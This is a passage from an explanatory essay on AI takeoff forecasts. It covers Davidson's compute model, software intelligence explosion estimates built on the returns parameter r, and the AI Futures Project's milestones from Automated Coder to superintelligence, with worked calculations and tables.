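The last step, from five years to three, comes from uncertainty about the inputs. Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times, with inputs drawn at random from ranges Davidson had chosen. Some combinations implied that existing AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development. Davidson considered this false, so the procedure redrew the values until they no longer implied it. This removed many cases with a wide gap, because if AGI takes little compute to train and the gap is wide, AI that can do 20% of tasks should already exist. The median gap fell from 4 orders of magnitude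 to 3.3, and the median takeoff fell to about four years. In many runs, AI research was also easier to automate than other work, which brought the median down to about three.

| Percentile | Simulations: whole economy | Simulations: AI research and development | Davidson's own view: whole economy | Davidson's own view: AI research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years | 1 year |
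| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 20 years | 25 years |

The simulated figures include only runs in which AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. In one place, Open Philanthropy's summary gives the 90th percentile for the whole economy as about 11 years instead of 12.5. Either way, the middle 80% of simulated takeoff times range from under a year to more than a decade, so "three years" is a very rough central guess.

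Davidson's own view is even less certain. He adds about 10 percentage points to the probability that takeoff takes less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model cannot represent. He also expects takeoff to generally take about 30% longer, since companies need time to gather training data, put AI to work in their own research and move people to new tasks. He made these adjustments by eye, and they leave the median for the whole economy almost unchanged because one shortens takeoff and the other lengthens it.

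### Why AI research gives a longer takeoff

The table has two sets of results because the model can apply the same percentages to different groups of tasks. The median time from 20% to 100% is 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks in research on AI software and hardware.

Takeoff is slower for research tasks than for tasks in the whole economy, even though research tasks are often easier to automate in the model, because the research count starts earlier. AI can automate 20% of research tasks while it is still speeding up progress only a little. By the time it can automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it might already be able to automate 40% or more of research tasks, and effective compute is growing much faster. The economy-wide count therefore leaves out the slow early years.

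Both medians come from the same 10,000 simulated histories, so the 1.4-year difference between them doesn't come from any disagreement about how AI develops. When Davidson uses his single best guesses, with only a slight advantage for research, the two measures are much closer, at 5.0 and 5.5 years.

### A wider gap brings AGI sooner

A wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI earlier, if the compute needed for AGI stays the same. Suppose AGI takes 10^36 FLOP. With a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP. With a gap of 6, it can do so at 10^30, and takeoff lasts longer because it covers 2 more orders of magnitude. The world has to cover those 2 either way, but with the wider gap it has substantial help from AI while doing so, and it reaches 10^36 sooner.

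Davidson estimates that help from AI before AGI brings AGI forward by about six years in his best-guess case. This accounts for much of the ten-year difference between his median date of 2043 and the 2053 he gives for Bio Anchors. He concludes that reaching 2060 without AGI would probably require both that AGI is very hard to train and that the gap is narrow. Otherwise, weaker AI would arrive decades earlier and speed up the rest of the work.

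The trade-off holds only if the difficulty of AGI stays the same. If AGI is easier to train, it arrives sooner. Takeoff is also faster, because there is less room for a wide gap and developers can still add many unused chips to their training runs. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for AGI from 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. The requirement for AGI affects takeoff speed more than any other input in his analysis, and the gap has the second-largest effect.

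AI may also need less training if developers let it think for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a math problem and choosing the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and it brings the date forward by about five years in his best-guess case. It also complicates his definitions, because a very large number of AIs that each fall short of AGI might together replace the whole cognitive workforce. Takeoff would then end before AGI, in his strict sense, had arrived.

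### From AGI to superintelligence

Takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins about where takeoff in Davidson's sense ends. Davidson defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. His best guess is that it would follow AGI in less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down.

The argument rests on the number of AI researchers that would suddenly be available. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson supposes that 20,000 people double the efficiency of algorithms every two years, which is 40,000 years of work per doubling. By the time AGI arrives, the same improvement might take 100 times as much effort, or 4 million years of work. Now suppose, cautiously, that AGI took only 10^32 FLOP to train over four months. A tenth of the computing power used for training could then run about 100 million copies, and

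4 million / 100 million = 0.04 years,

or about two weeks. Davidson says about a month. Since algorithms were already doubling in efficiency roughly once a year when he wrote, even a tenfold increase in research effort would be a large change.

This calculation assumes that 100 million AI researchers would achieve as much as 100 million years of human work in a year. In practice they might have to wait for experiments, or for training runs that last months, and further improvements might be much harder to find than Davidson supposes. If AGI took less than about 10^28 FLOP to train, there might also be too few chips to run enough copies. He still expects superintelligence within a year, partly because AI would have begun to speed up chip design and production years before AGI. But this interval was not his main subject, and he doesn't report a distribution of simulated results for it, as he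 does for the three-year median.

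## Why do some models use automated AI research as the threshold instead of AGI?

Davidson's AGI must be able to do every cognitive task in the economy, but much of the acceleration in his simulations comes from one field, the research that improves AI. If AI could do all of that research, it would produce better AI researchers, which would improve AI faster still. This loop doesn't require AI that can draft a contract or read an X-ray. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in the 1960s and called it an intelligence explosion. Some recent models start takeoff at the point where the loop could begin.

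In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call the technology that would automate AI research ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). They ask what would happen if ASARA arrived and the stock of chips then stopped growing. Better algorithms, training methods and data make AI more capable on existing chips, so progress might keep speeding up without new factories, which they call a software intelligence explosion. This requires even less automation than Davidson's 2023 count of AI research tasks, which included hardware research, because people could still design the chips.

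### When the two thresholds would come apart

AI companies have reasons to automate their own research first. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. Seventeen expected AI to become very good at programming and then move on to research. One thought $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make research a better use of scarce chips than serving customers. Another said the companies know far less about every other field than about AI. The researcher gave this as a reason for them to sell AI to outside specialists, but it also suggests that medicine and law could lag behind.

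The two thresholds would nearly coincide if the abilities needed for AI research were also enough for most other work. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. If AI acquires that kind of judgment only by becoming more generally intelligent, a system that can run a research program may also be able to run a legal case. Recent progress gives this some support. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes current systems as getting better at many tasks at once instead of becoming superhuman at a few.

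Even so, one task that AI is slow to learn would be enough to separate the thresholds. AI that could do everything except, say, judge a patient's condition from a short conversation would fall short of Davidson's AGI but could still be ASARA. The reverse is also possible, if choosing research directions is the last thing AI learns.

Automated AI research and AGI could also be far apart in capability but close together in time. Once AI can do AI research, it can work on whatever skills it still lacks. How long it takes to gain them would depend partly on whether they require data from hospitals and courtrooms, which better algorithms can't supply.

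### Three versions of ASARA

Eth and Davidson define ASARA as AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a company advancing the state of the art. The definition specifies the range of work the AI can do but not how much of it. They say the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, in which case 10 million of them would do only as much as a few thousand people. They expect this stage to be short and think AI will do orders of magnitude more research than people soon afterward.

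A simulation needs a specific amount of labor to start from, so *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines ASARA as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is a 900-fold increase in research labor. Real systems may have quite different strengths, but they qualify as ASARA if they speed up AI progress by as much as this workforce would.

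Field and colleagues chose a much looser definition to avoid influencing their interviewees' answers. Their ASARA only has to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading AI models.

| Version of ASARA | Requirement | At a company with 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Can substitute for any remote research worker | AI can do all of their work, at no set scale or speed |
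| Davidson and Houlden | Replaces each researcher with 30 equals at 30 times human speed | 30,000 systems do the work of 900,000 people |
| Field and colleagues | Contributes meaningfully | All 1,000 people may still be at work, with help from AI |

AI may have met the loosest definition before the interviews took place. Several AI researchers had told Eth and Davidson that Copilot, an assistant that completes code, roughly doubled their programming productivity. One researcher in the interviews saw no sharp threshold and compared ASARA to a growing supply of labor.

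Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They might have been thinking of anything from better coding tools to laboratories without people, so their answers are poor evidence about what would follow a 900-fold increase in labor.

### When progress feeds on itself

Eth and Davidson explain the condition for an explosion with a toy example in which a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. They call this researcher an "AGI", although it only has to be able to do software research. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If six papers are needed for the next doubling and 18 for the one after that, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If 2, 3 and 4.5 papers are needed instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months,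 and progress accelerates.

The number r measures the balance between growing research effort and rising difficulty. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work people and AI have ever put into the field. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when another improvement helps research as much.

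Suppose ASARA does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. The value of r then determines whether progress speeds up:

1. Each doubling of effort gives r doublings of software, so one doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of effort. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling multiplies cumulative effort by the same factor, but from a higher base. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the doubling before it.
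3. The software is now twice as good, so the AI workforce gets through twice as much work per day.
4. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is 1, this ratio is 1 and software keeps doubling at a steady rate. When r is above 1, the ratio is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, while an r below 1 makes each doubling take longer.

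Eth and Davidson work out two cases in which the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, and with r = 3, it takes 0.63 times as long.

| Doubling of software | Time if r = 0.7 | Time if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 41 days | 19 days |
| 3rd | 55 days | 12 days |
| 4th | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| 5th | 100 days | 4.8 days |

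Five doublings make software 32 times better. They take about ten months if r is 0.7 and two and a half months if r is 3. If r stayed at 3 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first three months, which is impossible.

Progress can also be very fast for a while when r is below 1. If r were 0.9 and the first doubling took three days, software would still double about 30 times in the first year. Eth and Davidson estimate that this would equal about five years of progress at the pace when they wrote.

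These examples assume that ten researchers achieve as much in one month as one researcher does in ten. Davidson and Houlden drop this assumption by adding a second number, p, which makes the ratio

2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

In their central assumptions, p is about 0.3, so doubling the labor makes research only 1.23 times as fast. With r = 3, each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last instead of 63%, and with r = 0.7, it takes 9% longer instead of 35%. Progress still speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, but much more gradually.

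### The evidence on r

Past research by people gives a way to estimate r before ASARA exists. If software has been improving at a steady rate, r is roughly its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied more careful versions of this comparison to several kinds of software. These are their central estimates:

| Field | What improved | r |
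|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Strength for a given amount of computation | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | Speed at finding the best way to allocate limited resources | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Computation needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers | Speed at solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |

The chess estimate has the best data. Developers of the free chess program Stockfish test each proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program, so effort and results are both well documented. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the research, gives r for chess as 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is just below the threshold, and the error is large enough that the true value could be above it.

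For each of the other four fields, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which amounts to a single data point. They measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. The 90% range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and none of the four central estimates differs from 1 by a statistically significant amount. Epoch AI thinks it very plausible that returns to software research are above 1, but doesn't consider the data strong evidence that software alone could cause an explosion.

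The estimates suggest that research has unusually high returns in software. Epoch AI estimates that r is only about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole.

Other models use the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, takes a figure of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues, uses it to calculate an input, and allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in that input.

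Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI have since made estimates for language models, the kind of AI most likely to lead to ASARA. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they first measure effort by the number of published papers, which gives a central value above 1 and higher than the value for computer vision. Then they try using the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power instead. They put the growth rate of training efficiency at 1.1, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85, and give computing power two-thirds of the weight. With those figures,

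r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

So r can be above or below the threshold depending on how effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that if computing power for experiments stayed fixed, all their estimates would fall by about two-thirds, to below 1.

### How much of r is guesswork?

Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjust it in five steps to describe the world just after ASARA arrives:

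| Reason for the adjustment | New value of r |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable, which helps research more than extra copies do | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its main training, for example through fine-tuning and better tools | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers, on which new ideas are easy to find | 1.7 |
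| Improvements get harder to find in the years before ASARA arrives | 1.2 |

Only the starting value of r is measured. The adjustments to it rely on both data and judgment, and they are large compared with the gap between the final value of 1.2 and the threshold. For example, the first adjustment doubles r, which is a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If Davidson and Houlden had used 1.7, the final value would have been about 1.0.

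The starting point is also debatable. Davidson and Houlden call computer vision the best data available, but Epoch AI gives more weight to chess. Applying the same adjustments to the chess estimate would give about 0.7. Computer vision is much closer to modern AI, though, and Eth and Davidson treat chess as less relevant because the chess algorithms in the study did not use deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. The chess data are the most detailed, but they may therefore tell us little about ASARA.

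More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, since it's hard to know which research contributed to which improvements. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a component of modern language models that came from computer vision and so would be missed by a count of papers about language. They think including outside research might well raise r, because effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies. Erdil and colleagues raise a more basic problem. They often could not find a measure of effort that met even the minimum standard of predicting progress better than the assumption that effort makes no difference.

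Davidson and Houlden accept much of this. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warn of "garbage in, garbage out", and use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with about 60% of the weight on values above 1.

They also address the objection that the result depends on guesses about capability. In an appendix, they count only improvements that let the same chips run more copies of an AI, leaving out gains in each copy's intelligence. The computer vision figure of 1.4 then falls to about 1, because more efficient training doesn't reduce the compute needed to run an AI by the same amount. Counting methods that shrink or speed up a trained model raises the figure to between 1 and 2. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1.

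This reply is weaker than it seems, because the calculation in the appendix omits the three reductions in the main estimate, which together lower r from 4 to 1.2. If they apply to efficiency in the same proportion, a value between 1 and 2 falls to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for an explosion therefore does seem to rely on AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous. That is reasonable to expect, but it is also the hardest part to measure.

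### How large an explosion?

Even if r starts above 1, it will fall as software approaches the best that any algorithm could do. Davidson and Houlden therefore combine r with two other main inputs:

| Input | Range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress when ASARA arrives | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance from ASARA to the limits of software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 orders of magnitude |

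Davidson and Houlden compare several rough estimates of the initial speed-up. An earlier survey asked five AI researchers how much ASARA would speed up AI progress as a whole, and the answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, they convert the average to a tenfold speed-up in software. When the survey asked about each source of the speed-up separately, the answers implied a factor of 28. A simple formula for research output gives 15. They settle on 8, partly because weaker AI will already have found the easier improvements.

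The most speculative input is how much more efficient AI training can become before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's learning from birth to adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP. If ASARA takes 10^28 FLOP to train, its training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. It could also surpass human learning, because people spend most of their lives on things that have nothing to do with AI research and may see far too few examples for a brain of their size. Davidson and Houlden admit that their figures for these further gains involve a fair amount of guesswork.

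In the model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, or roughly 2 of the 11 orders of magnitude. So in the central case, progress accelerates slightly at first and then slows down.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. They report the results as years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and computing power:

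| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, which often wrote nonsense, to ChatGPT, and from ChatGPT to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In this scenario, progress would start from systems that already match people at AI research, so it would lead to AI clearly superhuman in many fields.

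The one-year results owe surprisingly little to acceleration. Because software accounts for only half of recent progress, three years of overall progress is equivalent to six years of software progress. A steady sixfold speed-up would deliver that in a year. Davidson and Houlden treat every doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which makes the chance of a speed-up of at least six

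ln(32/6) / ln(32/2) ≈ 60%.

Ten years of progress would require a steady 20-fold speed-up, which has a probability of 17%. Both figures are very close to the model's results, although this calculation assumes no acceleration. Acceleration matters more for short bursts. Three years of progress in four months would require a steady 18-fold speed-up, which has a probability of 21%, about half the model's 40%.

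The initial speed-up depends on how ASARA is defined. In the formula that gives 15, using 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times, and making each of them think 30 times faster multiplies that by 5.5. With a lower bar, such as a tenfold increase in research labor, the same formula would give an initial speed-up of only 2 or 3. Davidson and Houlden rejected a bar that low because progress would start slowly, and growth in computing power, which their model leaves out, would make a large difference over the following years. They also rejected a very high bar, such as a 100,000-fold increase, because much of the explosion would be over before AI reached it.

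To avoid depending on one arbitrary point, Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI's contribution grows gradually over five years, from a 10% boost to software progress to the full effect of ASARA. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years rises from 17% to 32%. They think this is because the simulation begins earlier, when r is higher and software is further from its limits.

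## Which milestones does the AI Futures Project use in place of AGI?

The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones, running from automated coding to superintelligence, whereas Davidson and Houlden needed one starting point for their calculation. The project's researchers are best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025. In the scenario, as co-author Eli Lifland describes it in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, AI comes close to taking over all the coding at a leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year after coding is automated. In December 2025 the project replaced the forecasting models behind the scenario with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model, which gives a date for each milestone.

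The AI Futures Project said in a footnote to its announcement of this model that "we basically abandon the term" AGI, since people define it in different ways. The project still uses the word loosely for the whole set of milestones.

However, the AI Futures Project does define AGI in some charts, such as those it published in August 2026 to show how its AGI forecasts had changed since 2021. In these charts, AGI means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project probably still uses the term because Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, were forecasting dates for AGI long before they defined TED-AI. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland says that they have more past data for the AGI median than for any other figure.

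Those data combine forecasts of different milestones. Kokotajlo's November 2023 entry was an estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and Lifland's 2021 entry was a forecast of "transformative AI". Some of the movement in the charts may therefore come from changes in the milestone being forecast.

### The test for each milestone

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the superhuman coder, which was the main milestone in *AI 2027*. The other five milestones belong to the AI Futures Model.

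| Milestone | Kind of work | Test | Limit on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Coding | The company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer | 5% of the company's |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Coding | AI alone is as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI | 5% of the company's |
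| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI research | AI has research taste as good as that of a human staff in which everyone matches the best researcher, and is also an AC | 1% of the company's for research taste, 5% for coding |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI research | AI is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best is ahead of the median | Same as for SAR |
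| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive work | AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States | Half of US computing power for AI must be enough for any tenth of those jobs |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive work | AI could do the same 95% of jobs, and is ahead of the best human by twice as much as the best is ahead of the median professional | No separate limit |

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The definitions of the superhuman coder and the AC don't require it, though Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much taste as a median researcher at a leading company.

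The superhuman coder is a much higher bar than the AC, which only has to match the human staff. It requires 30 times as many agents working at 30 times the speed. That is a 900-fold increase, the same as in Davidson and Houlden's version of ASARA, though only for coding. The project relaxed its definition of the SAR in the same way. In its earlier work, a SAR had to do as much as a staff of top researchers 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast.

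The name "Automated Coder" (AC) could be misleading, because people might still add something by working alongside an AI that meets the milestone. The test compares a company that has AI and no human coders with one that has human coders and no AI. The AC has arrived if the first company does at least as well as the second.

The limits on computing power exclude an AI that can do the work only by using most of a company's chips. The SAR gets a smaller share for research taste than for coding because companies currently spend more human labor on coding than on choosing experiments. The TED-AI test also has a limit on scale. If half of the country's AI chips can replace a tenth of the remote workers in question, all of the chips could replace about a fifth, so TED-AI could arrive when there are far too few chips to replace everyone. In Davidson's terms, it would be close to AGI but well short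 of 100%-AI.

The tests for TED-AI and superintelligence also give the system the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The three-month limit is stricter than Davidson's "readily", which allows organizations a year to adapt. But the TED-AI test covers only remote jobs, so it excludes the mental part of a plumber's work, which Davidson includes. The test also seems easier than the definition of TED-AI, because automating a job may require AI to match a typical worker rather than a top expert.

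### How far above the best human?

Two of the tests require AI to be twice as far ahead of the best person as that person is ahead of the median. The project measures these distances in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far someone is from the average of a group. For the SIAR, the project scores the AI by its rank among an imagined unlimited supply of researchers like those at the company, as if drawn from parallel Earths.

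Suppose the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median. A SIAR would then score

3 + 2 × 3 = 9.

In a normal distribution, about one person in 10^19 scores that high. Far fewer than 10^19 people have ever lived, so no one could check the milestone by comparing the AI with real researchers. The milestone still has a definite place in the simulation, as the project requires.

In the definition of superintelligence, the "median professional" is the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American college admission test, had trained for the job. This keeps the standard from depending on how many people work in each profession and how able they are.

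The simulation mainly tracks how far AI can automate and speed up research on AI software. The dates for TED-AI and superintelligence also depend on a very rough conversion from this to general ability, which the dates for the AC and SAR don't need.

### The three stages of the model

The AI Futures Model uses the same formulas throughout, but the AI Futures Project divides the results into three stages because different things drive progress in each.

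The first stage ends with the AC. In the December 2025 version, it starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, of the length of coding task that AI can complete. The forecasters guess what length would be enough for an AC and extend the trend until it gets there. They also allow for three things that could bend it:

- Spending, chips and staff may grow more slowly than before.
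- AI may speed up the research that improves AI.
- Each further doubling of task length may take less progress than the last.

In the second stage, AI goes from AC to SAR by acquiring research taste. Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but its chips still limit how many it can run. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Lifland's central estimate was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher does. With a top researcher's taste, a company with enough chips for 100 experiments could learn as much as a median researcher would from 370.

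The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. If AI learns coding and taste at about the same time, this stage could be very short.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and goes from SAR through the SIAR and TED-AI to superintelligence. In some runs this takes only months. In others, the acceleration stops, and AI reaches superintelligence only once more computing power is available.

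### Acceleration from research taste alone

Davidson and Houlden's software intelligence explosion can come from better software of every kind. The AI Futures Project asks a narrower question, because it expects research taste to be the main driver of any such explosion. It supposes that AI has fully automated research, then holds computing power and coding ability fixed so that only taste can improve. If AI still doubles its uplift in less and less time, the project calls the result a "taste-only singularity". (Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software research.)

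In this loop, better taste gets more out of each experiment, which leads to better software and so to more effective compute. More effective compute then gives the next AI better taste. Progress accelerates if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

The project combines three estimates to find out which effect is stronger:

- how much more value top researchers get from each experiment than median ones
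- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how much research it takes to make software more efficient

With Lifland's central values, the length of each doubling compared with the one before is

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2.

This has the same form as 2^(1/r − 1), the ratio in Eth and Davidson's example, with r at about 0.8. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone does not cause acceleration.

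The estimates are very uncertain, though, and the ratio is below 1 in 38% of the runs with Lifland's parameters. Davidson and Houlden's figure of about 60% for acceleration isn't directly comparable, because it covers every kind of software improvement.

The estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves is the weakest of the three. The project had no long record of AI choosing experiments, so it looked at how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability on various other measures. Davidson's use of Go is similar and has the same problem, which is that AI might move through the human range much faster or more slowly in research than in the fields with good data.

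Some more direct evidence was available by August 2026. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. In response to P-Zero's work, Lifland increased his estimated rate of improvement in taste by about 10%. He also raised his estimate of the advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7 to 4. Both changes make acceleration from taste alone more likely than the December figure of 38%.

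A fast takeoff does not require this kind of acceleration, since companies can also add chips and improve automated coding. In Lifland's December runs, 26% went from AC to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% did so in less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% for his own forecast. He raised the three-year figure more mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes chips or automates the wider economy, and a year or more might be long enough for those to matter.

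### Why takeoff was faster in AI 2027

The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* was simpler. For each gap between two milestones, the forecasters estimated how long people alone would need to cross it. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the gap, and simulated the time in between. For example, if people would need four years and AI makes progress eight times as fast, the gap takes six months.

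Some of the estimates for later gaps depended on r. The forecasters roughly calculated r from their estimate for the first gap, between the superhuman coder and the SAR, and used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. These values give ratios of 0.64 and 0.78 in the formula above, so each doubling of uplift took around 70% as long as the last.

The difference from the new model's 1.2 is large. Suppose uplift takes three months to double the first time. Four doublings, or a 16-fold increase, then take

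3 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³) ≈ 7.6 months

with the older ratio of 0.7, and about 16 months with the newer one. The project thinks that most of the difference comes from its new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. It had already estimated the advantage of top researchers for *AI 2027*, and it considers its new assumption about the difficulty of finding ideas fairly favorable to a fast takeoff.

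Only 17% of the December runs have a ratio below 0.7, but the new model gives a 38% chance that AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as the old model's median. (This is a different 38% from the share of runs with a taste-only singularity.) So more than half of these fast takeoffs have weaker feedback from taste than *AI 2027* assumed. The project thinks the two models differ less than their ratios suggest mainly because the new one includes growth in computing power, which the old one left out.

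Growth in computing power also makes very slow takeoffs less likely, because a company whose software progress is slowing can still build larger systems. The old model's results were more extreme in both directions.

The August 2026 version made the fastest takeoffs less likely by including the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. The forecasters also make their own adjustments. In a quarter of the runs, Halstead sets a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI to allow for unforeseen research delays. In some runs, he also caps the interval at two, five or ten years to represent faster chip production. These limits are judgment calls, and they affect the very short and very long takeoffs that people disagree about most.

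### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an AC requires. The December version relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, that AI completes at a given success rate. In August 2026 the project added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

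No one knows what time horizon an AC needs. In April 2025 Lifland guessed ten years for a superhuman coder, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast with him, guessed six weeks. One argument is that no finite horizon is enough, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. For that reason the project expects the time-horizon trend to accelerate. But METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the assumed acceleration can move the AC's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

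The revenue method uses the leading AI developer's annual revenue as a sign of how much its models can do. The project relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold annual growth, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as their central estimate. Revenue is an indirect measure of coding ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

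Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at leading companies. All the forecasters give the most weight to the method based on coding uplift, partly because they find it easier to estimate the uplift an AC would bring than the time horizon it would need.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this contribution grows exponentially. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give Kokotajlo's central estimates:

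| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Uplift in August 2026 | 2 |
| Uplift when the AC arrives | 20 |
| Time for (uplift − 1) to double | 5 months |

AI's contribution has to grow from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19. That takes

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings,

and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028.

The required uplift is as high as 20, even though an AC only has to match human coders, because uplift measures what people and AI achieve together. AI that can barely do the hardest coding tasks on its own will probably do most of the others far faster than people can, so engineers who use it could be many times more productive. The full model's median uplift at the AC is 32. Kokotajlo uses a lower figure because the model doesn't account for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

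Using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. The present uplift matters much more, and estimates of it vary widely. When METR studied developers using AI, it found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. It thought the result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, these are the results:

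| Present uplift | Time until the AC |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | about 44 months |
| 1.2 | about 33 months |
| 2 | about 21 months |
| 4 | about 13 months |

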